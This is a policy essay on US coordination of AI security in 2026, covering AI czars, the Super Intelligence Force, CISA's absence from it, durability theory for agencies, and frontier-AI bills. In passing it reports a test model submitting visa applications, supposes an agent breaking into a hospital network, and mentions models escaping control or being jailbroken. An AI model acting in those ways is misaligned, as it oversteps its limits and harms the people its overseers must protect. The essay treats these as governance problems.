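
The office's staff shrank under Trump. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that the office's head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June 2026 and later joined OpenAI. It also reports that the director, Sean Cairncross, held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, after Commerce's export controls had taken the company's models offline. Commerce had the legal power to impose the controls, and Cairncross helped deal with the consequences.

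Isenstadt and Curi's sources described Cairncross's departure in November as amicable and said he wanted to give the Senate time to confirm a successor before Democrats took control. But Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relays reports that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed for him to leave, arguing that he lacked the credentials. If so, his mandate from Congress gave him little protection once the president's chief of staff opposed him.

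### Sacks, Wiles and Clayton

Trump has had three different AI coordinators. David Sacks became his AI and crypto adviser in January 2025, as a part-time government employee limited to 130 days of work a year. Susie Wiles coordinated AI as chief of staff, without a formal AI title. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became AI czar in October 2026.

| Power | Sacks | Wiles | Clayton |
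|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Direct, even after he left | Closest of all the staff | Reports to Trump and the chief of staff |
| Budgets | None | None of her own | Intelligence spending; review of cyber budgets while he is acting cyber director |
| Staff | A few aides | No AI office | Intelligence and cyber staff with other duties |
| Meetings and papers | Helped write the 2025 AI plan | Routed the agencies' work | Chairs the Super Intelligence Force |
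| Reports from agencies | A review of Biden's AI measures in 2025 | Could ask for them | No publicly known duty on agencies |

Sacks's main product was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he wrote with the president's science adviser and the acting national security adviser. It recommended more than 90 actions for agencies to carry out. His best-known intervention, the call that delayed the June 2026 order, came after he had left the post. Officials had by then worked on the text for months, according to The Daily Beast's *Rift emerges inside White House over AI regulation*. Access alone was enough to delay the order, but setting up a testing programme would also have required agencies to do the work.

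Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) gave Wiles a smaller role than The Information did, finding in June that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts could be right, since a chief of staff can decide where papers go without working on their contents. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), she and Sacks helped play down Kevin Hassett's licensing idea in May.

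Wiles's power came from Trump's confidence in her. She was often the last person he consulted before a major decision, according to *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026). Even so, she failed to talk him out of war with Iran, and her control of the formal process did not stop Sacks's call. Trump lost confidence in her when he blamed her for the midterm losses.

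The NSC staff had already shrunk before Miller took over, which widened the gap that The Information reported afterward. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, dismissed more than 100 NSC officials or sent them back to their departments. Estimates of the remaining staff ranged from about 50 to more than 150, compared with over 300 under Biden. The administration wanted fewer layers and less independent policymaking by the staff, which is a reasonable aim after cases like Iran-Contra. But the committees need people to write options papers, record decisions and check whether departments follow them. With fewer staff to do this, more of the work fell to Wiles and to cabinet secretaries such as Bessent.

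Treasury Secretary Bessent had become a kind of coordinator without a formal mandate. Axios reported that he was the point of contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic, although he did not oversee AI testing. Choosing him as czar would have put Treasury in charge of settling disputes in which it was often a party.

Clayton has a similar problem. He now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The agencies he oversees want early access to powerful models, and some want to use the models for espionage. A company or civilian agency with a different interest has to trust him to hear both sides fairly.

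Clayton's other jobs give him more influence than the czar's title alone. By law, the director of national intelligence puts together the main intelligence budget, which pays for part of the NSA's work. On 23 November he also became acting national cyber director. Trump had first given that post to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Starks (2026), in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*, reports that Clayton took over when she became the nominee. Federal law generally bars nominees from filling the same job temporarily, which probably explains the switch.

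For now, Clayton can review cyber budgets across the government as well as shape intelligence spending. A former official told Sabin that this could concentrate more authority in the White House (*Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, 2026). The arrangement should end when the Senate confirms Davies. It also gives one person three demanding jobs, none of which includes a say over the budget of BIS or CAISI.

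### How the Super Intelligence Force works

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of AI companies. The accord, which he called "morally binding", contained four safety commitments and no deadlines. He announced the Force on 4 October, with Clayton as chair and three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

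Besides Bessent and Vance, the task force includes the secretary of war and Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its main task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump also wants it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

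The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that should end around 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also agreed to commission a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models and accountability for them. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed by Stan.

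The leaders then divided the work. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord, and Kupor would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Cairncross has since left. If the role of co-leader that Cairncross held belongs to the national cyber director, Clayton now holds both leadership roles in the group.

Michael's incident reporting system should give the government early warning when someone breaches a lab, steals from it or gets around a model's safeguards. It should also do so when a model itself misbehaves, as in the Force's first case, where an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They announced no penalty, and Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the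 Force has no statutory authority.

On 3 December the Force's four leaders and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met the six companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed on dates for the commitments, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test its models but had not signed the accord.

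| Matter | Position in early December 2026 | Who must act next |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Adopted | No one |
| Science advisers' study | Commissioned | President's council of science advisers |
| Internal safety team, outside auditor, and a timetable for technical controls | Companies agreed to all three by 31 December | Six companies |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | Companies agreed to have them by 31 January | Six companies |
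| Review by an independent board committee | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January | Six companies |
| Incident reporting system | Announced, with no reported start date | Michael |
| Division of AI regulation among agencies | Kupor has suggested it as a possible outcome | The Force, then Trump |
| Industry body to regulate itself | Clayton may allow one | Clayton and the companies |

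The deadlines are an achievement, because a company that misses one will have to explain itself. But the commitments are still loose. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The wording about boards is even weaker in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, but each company sets its own minimum standard.

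Kupor and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. They have a point, since a company that misleads investors about its audits can face lawsuits, and the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices. Ferguson therefore brings an enforcement power to the group, but that power belongs to the FTC and covers only false statements about safety, not poor safety itself.

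The table shows that the Force has asked little of departments. It has obtained promises from companies and commissioned advice for itself. No public record shows that it has made Commerce, Treasury or the Pentagon change a policy. The largest dispute between departments that autumn, over chips and Megaspeed, went to Trump on 5 November. Bessent and Hegseth, both members of the Force, took part, but no account gives the Force itself a role.

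### The missing cyber agency

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA was absent from the new task force. CISA works with the companies that run power grids, hospitals and water systems, and Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with many of those companies.

CISA belongs to Gold Eagle, where Verdict lists it alongside the White House, Treasury and the Department of War, so Trump has not shut the agency out of AI security. But the government now has two groups with different members, one that hears about software flaws and another that will hear about incidents at AI labs.

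Suppose a lab tells Michael that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's network. CISA would need the details quickly to warn other hospitals, and CAISI would need them to check whether other models can do the same. Michael's Pentagon office has no natural reason to think of telling either agency. A rule that every serious report must go to both within a day would solve most of this problem without giving CISA a seat on the Force.

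CISA may also have been too weak to argue for a seat. Trump's nominee to lead it, Michael LoSapio, faces opposition from senators of both parties. The agency is trying to rebuild after its losses. Its acting director said about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance and that it planned to hire at least 600 more.

### Does a coordinator only add a layer?

Critics of czars argue that a coordinator without legal authority adds meetings and delays and confuses people about who is in charge. AI companies have some reason to agree, because a company with a serious problem could reasonably call any of four contacts. NIST describes CAISI as the companies' main point of contact for testing, Michael wants their incident reports, Clayton runs the accord, and Amazon took its concerns to Bessent.

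The criticism is right about coordinators who have only a title, but a single agency would probably lack full authority too. Congress gave Ridge a department of 22 existing agencies in 2002, but the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon stayed outside it. Bush still needed a homeland security staff in the White House to coordinate the new department with them. An AI department would have the same problem, because it would be unlikely to take over military AI, intelligence work or the whole export control system.

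A coordinator can also succeed without signing authority. In 1998 Clinton asked John Koskinen, a former budget official, to make sure that government computers would keep working when the date changed to 2000. Koskinen had a tiny staff, but he reported to the president, and agencies had to send regular progress reports to the budget office, which published which ones were falling behind. Congress also provided more than $3 billion in emergency money. The government's important systems came through with few problems.

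No department wanted its computers to fail, though, and nobody could move the deadline. Koskinen had to overcome neglect and poor planning, not a conflict over goals. Much of AI security is similar. Sharing test results, sending incident reports to the right office and finishing a benchmark on time are jobs for a coordinator with a task list and the right to demand progress reports. But departments have conflicting goals when it comes to whether China should be able to rent advanced chips, and there a coordinator can only present the choice clearly to the president and make sure departments carry out the decision.

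Trump could strengthen the Force in this way without new legislation. He could require each department to report monthly on its AI security tasks, let Clayton see agencies' AI budget plans before the budget office settles them, and lend him a small full-time staff from CAISI, the NSA and CISA. He took a similar budget step in June, when the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* instructed the budget director to work with the national cyber director and CISA to find grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws.

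### A standing council

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, called for a more permanent body in its final report in March 2021. The vice president would chair this Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day. The commission reasoned that the NSC looks at technology as a security question, the National Economic Council as an economic one and the science office as a research one, so nobody below the president weighs all three together.

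The advantages of having the vice president as chair are that he outranks the cabinet secretaries, has no department to defend and can't be dismissed by the president. But he has influence only if the president listens to him. A new council would also overlap with the three existing ones, and Inglis's experience suggests that it would fight them over jurisdiction unless the president took the subject away from them.

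Biden did not adopt the plan. In October 2023 he instead created a White House AI Council, chaired by his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, and gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. The White House regularly announced that agencies had finished these tasks on time, but it was assessing its own work, and many of the tasks were reports or guidelines, which are easier to finish than a disputed rule. Even so, a chair close to the president, a written list and regular reporting together seem to have kept the agencies working through their tasks. The most contested AI rules of those years, on chips, came through the NSC staff and Commerce.

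A technology council would have helped most with problems like Treasury being put in charge of the vulnerability clearinghouse without explanation, where someone needed to ask which agency was best suited to the work. JD Vance could have brought Bessent and Lutnick together months earlier, but the council probably would not have settled the argument over chips because Trump still had to make up his mind.

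### Britain's cabinet committee

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in November 2026 that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. By convention, a Cabinet committee's decisions have the same force as those of the whole Cabinet, and every minister must support them publicly or resign. Civil servants in the Cabinet Office record the decisions and send them to the departments.

As in the United States, British ministers hold most statutory powers in their own names, so the prime minister can't normally sign a minister's regulation. But a British minister who loses an argument gets a written decision that colleagues have also seen. Lutnick, by contrast, reportedly left the Oval Office offering to develop more options.

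The committee is too new to have a record, and prime ministers can neglect committees or make the real decisions elsewhere, as presidents do. It will also take time that Burnham may not have. An American president could copy the committee's most useful feature without changing any law, by hearing the secretaries together and having the staff send each of them the decision in writing the same day.

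## Which structures outlast the people who made them

An American president could adopt Britain's practice of written Cabinet decisions in a day, and the next president could drop it just as quickly. Susie Wiles's coordination of AI policy barely outlasted her time as chief of staff. People who want a structure to last usually ask Congress to write it into law, but they need votes from members who would prefer a weaker version or none at all.

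### Agencies designed by their opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", in an essay summarised in Wikisum's *The politics of bureaucratic structure*. In his account, none of the groups that shape a new agency is mainly trying to make it work well. Opponents often lack the votes to stop it but have enough to change it, so they demand slow procedures, rights of appeal and limits on its powers. Supporters also restrict it, because they expect to lose an election one day and don't want their rivals to run it freely. The president wants as much control over it as possible.

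In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart found much the same in national security, but there the departments caused most of the problems. When Truman and Congress reorganised defence in 1947, the Navy's opposition severely weakened the Joint Chiefs of Staff from the start. The Navy, War, State and Justice Departments protected their own intelligence services, so the CIA began without the legal authority to do its job. The NSC was a by-product of the same bargaining.

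Zegart's own cases suggest the objection that a poor start doesn't determine how an agency turns out. The Joint Chiefs kept their bad design for nearly forty years, but several presidents used loopholes in the 1947 act to make the NSC staff useful. They could do this alone, whereas fixing the Joint Chiefs took another act of Congress. The vague law that let presidents build up the NSC staff also let Trump cut it by roughly half or more in 2025.

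Restrictive designs may also have a better purpose than sabotage. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) describes a rival theory from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. Congress and a president may both want a new policy but each fear that the other will distort it later. Detailed rules let them trust each other enough to agree.

### How long agencies last

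Both theories assume that a design will last once Congress has enacted it. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) studied how long agencies survive, using a list of 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended. Lewis gave the figure as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported it correctly.

Lewis took the list from the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies. He did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved whole into another department. He then estimated each agency's "hazard rate", the chance that a surviving agency will end in the next period. His model allowed for wars, unemployment, changes of party, the agency's size and whether it was meant to be temporary.

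In a given year, agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as comparable agencies founded by executive action. Lewis used a different statistical model in 2004 and found that founding an agency by statute raised its chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and fifty years by 20 to 30.

Some other protections seemed to help even more. The 2004 estimates imply that, other things being equal, a rule requiring members from both parties roughly tripled an agency's expected life, and fixed terms for its leaders increased it by about half. Running an agency by commission without such protections halved its expected life. Only 23 agencies had a party-balance rule, so the estimate of that rule's effect is imprecise. Fixed terms probably offer less protection now, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while they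 challenged their dismissals.

An agency was also about two-thirds more likely to end when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

The comparison between statutes and executive action is observational. Congress may legislate for agencies that already have powerful supporters, and those agencies might survive without a statute. Lewis controlled for the type of work and for political conditions when an agency was founded, but he had no direct measure of outside support.

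Survival also doesn't reliably show whether an agency succeeded. Four narcotics agencies ended when the government replaced them with a stronger one, the Drug Enforcement Administration. CAISI has changed its name and mission since 2023, but it would still count as surviving under Lewis's rules. So would ACDA, because his data stop before it merged into the State Department in 1999.

Some executive actions have lasted for decades. Clinton's 1995 order on export licensing is still formally in force after five changes of president. The main export control statute had lapsed in 1994, and presidents relied mostly on emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy each have a licensing role they would fight to keep, which probably protected the procedure better than a statute without such defenders would have.

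### What remained of Biden's order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, called for a "coordinated, Federal Government-wide approach" to AI. It set out eight broad principles, from safety to workers' rights, and gave special attention to models that could help people make weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that could escape human control. A year later the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then, though this was again its own assessment.

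Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That removed the basis for the order's main compulsory measure, under which developers of the largest models had to report their training runs and safety tests to Commerce. BIS had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those reports regular but never finished it. The White House AI Council also lost its mandate. Three days later Trump told his aides to review everything agencies had done under the order and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy.

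Much survived the revocation. It did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, because Commerce had set up the institute under NIST's existing powers. In April 2025 the budget office rewrote Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers that agencies had appointed. A pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power continued, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to advance a bill that would put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

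The structures that survived were mostly offices, staff and programmes that an existing department could keep running under its own authority. The reporting duty needed a president willing to enforce it. If BIS had finished its rule, Trump would have needed a separate process to repeal it, but he could have done that within months.

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on 24 October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered models for testing, and assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA and nuclear ones to the Energy Department. Trump's review covered the memorandum, but he did not revoke it along with Biden's executive order on AI. His own memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, deals with much of the same subject. The division of testing has partly survived the change of president, since CAISI, the institute's successor, still deals with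 the companies and the NSA still does cyber testing. Those agencies had the relevant expertise before Biden's memorandum assigned them these roles, so the memorandum may have contributed little to the division's survival.

### Offices without officials

Congress can create a post in the White House, but it can't make the president use it. In August 2007 it created a post for a coordinator of efforts to prevent the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction. The coordinator, who needed Senate confirmation, was to advise the president, write a national strategy and oversee the agencies' budgets for the work. President George W. Bush, whose administration had opposed the post, left office without nominating anyone.

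Barack Obama cared a great deal about nuclear terrorism but didn't fill the post either. In 2009 he gave the work to Gary Samore, and it got done outside the office Congress had designed. Because Samore was on the NSC staff, Obama could choose him immediately, without Senate confirmation, and Congress had much less power to make him testify.

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, and Biden opened it the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. After Trump returned, the office was nearly empty, even though the law creating it was still in force and bird flu was spreading through American dairy herds. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity for the White House from the NSC staff, resigned in July 2025.

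Lewis's method records whether an agency exists, so an office with no director or staff could count as a survivor. His figures therefore probably overstate how well a statute protects an agency's work, at least for small White House offices. A department like Commerce is harder to neglect completely, because companies need its licences and complain to members of Congress when it stops issuing them.

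Presidents don't always ignore such posts. Biden and Trump both nominated people to lead the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). But Trump's last director left after less than two years, and the acting director now has two other jobs.

### The designs before Congress

In late 2026 members of Congress had several ways to give AI security a firmer legal basis. The most modest is the bill on CAISI, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June. The bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the office into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, a sum Obernolte called "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he proposed $100 million and the removal of a cap on expert staff, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Congress would still have to provide the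 money each year, so the law could make CAISI permanent but leave it underfunded.

Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan also lead the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Frontier developers would have to register, publish their safety plans, report incidents and pass an annual audit by a licensed outside body. In an emergency, according to PolicyRisk, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

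In return, the labs would escape many state laws on frontier AI. That exchange looks like the kind of bargain Moe described, but the result wouldn't necessarily be bad. One national audit could be easier for companies and still stricter than what most states now require.

Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published on 16 October, uses the same figures for deaths and damage but gives Commerce much less power. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. Outside evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence.

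Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft bill would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on labs' security and on models that escape containment.

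The case for the court is stronger than its critics allow. In June BIS forced two Anthropic models offline for 18 days on a warning that outsiders still can't assess. A judge would have asked for evidence, and a single route to suspension would stop two agencies from reaching opposite conclusions about one model. But Anthropic wrote these limits on a power that the government had just used against it, and a court could be too slow if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

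Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead put the Energy Department in charge. Their September 2025 bill would require the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In 2023 the same senators proposed a new independent body to license advanced models. Using an existing department would save years of setup, and Energy already has laboratories and staff with security clearances. A new agency could focus on this one mission, but it would have to compete with the NSA and the labs for the same few experts.

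Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. All bills from the old Congress expire then, so sponsors will have to start again. The House was moving slowly even before the election. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Design | Main supporters | Who would gain power | Likely effect of the midterms |
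|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for CAISI | Obernolte; unanimous House committee | CAISI, with more money but no known power to compel labs | Small, since both parties already agree |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and members of both parties | Commerce and licensed auditors | Better chance of a vote; Democrats may want stricter terms |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Federal courts, at Commerce's request | Worse, because Democrats can hold out for more |
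| Compulsory tests at Energy | Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Better chance of a hearing; Trump may object |
| New licensing agency | Hawley and Blumenthal in 2023 | An independent body | Easier to propose, still hard to enact |

Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats should act before the next presidential election. But Trump can still veto their bills. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought, the morning after the congressional election, that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so even on those figures Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

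That is difficult but has been done. Congress created ONCD in the annual defence bill, which it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. Few members like to vote against military pay, so a provision on AI security would probably have its best chance in the annual defence bill too.

Lewis's work suggests that Congress tends to limit a president's control over an agency when it expects to disagree with him. Democrats will therefore probably ask for detailed duties and protected officials, and Trump will ask for discretion. The compromise could easily be an office with many duties and little authority.

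### How much to fix in law

Detailed law is risky in a field that changes every few months. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Biden's order used the same number in 2023. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer. The definition could therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover, only months after the sponsors chose it.

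Defining terms can be as hard as setting numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another framework for relying on "severe risk" without defining it and on tests that nobody has developed. It pointed out that in 2022 Congress ordered companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count.

Leaving such details to an agency solves this problem, but officials who dislike a law can then use their discretion to weaken it. Anthropic's draft gives Commerce too little discretion. Hashim notes that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, and that states would lose much of their power to fill the gap, leaving only Congress able to strengthen the rules.

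It makes more sense to write into law the parts that should go out of date slowly, such as an agency's right to see a model, its duty to share test results and another department's right to appeal. Thresholds and test methods could stay in regulations that the agency must review every year. A hostile administration could still set a useless threshold, but it would have to do so publicly, with reasons that a court could examine.

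Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Energy Department would have to propose a permanent system within 360 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The expiry date would force Congress to look at the subject again, but Congress can let a useful programme die by accident. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend CISA's programme for securing dangerous chemical plants, but one senator objected to a quick vote, the law lapsed, and the inspections stopped. Putting the expiry date on the threshold instead of the testing office would avoid the worst of this, because the staff who could propose a better threshold would remain.
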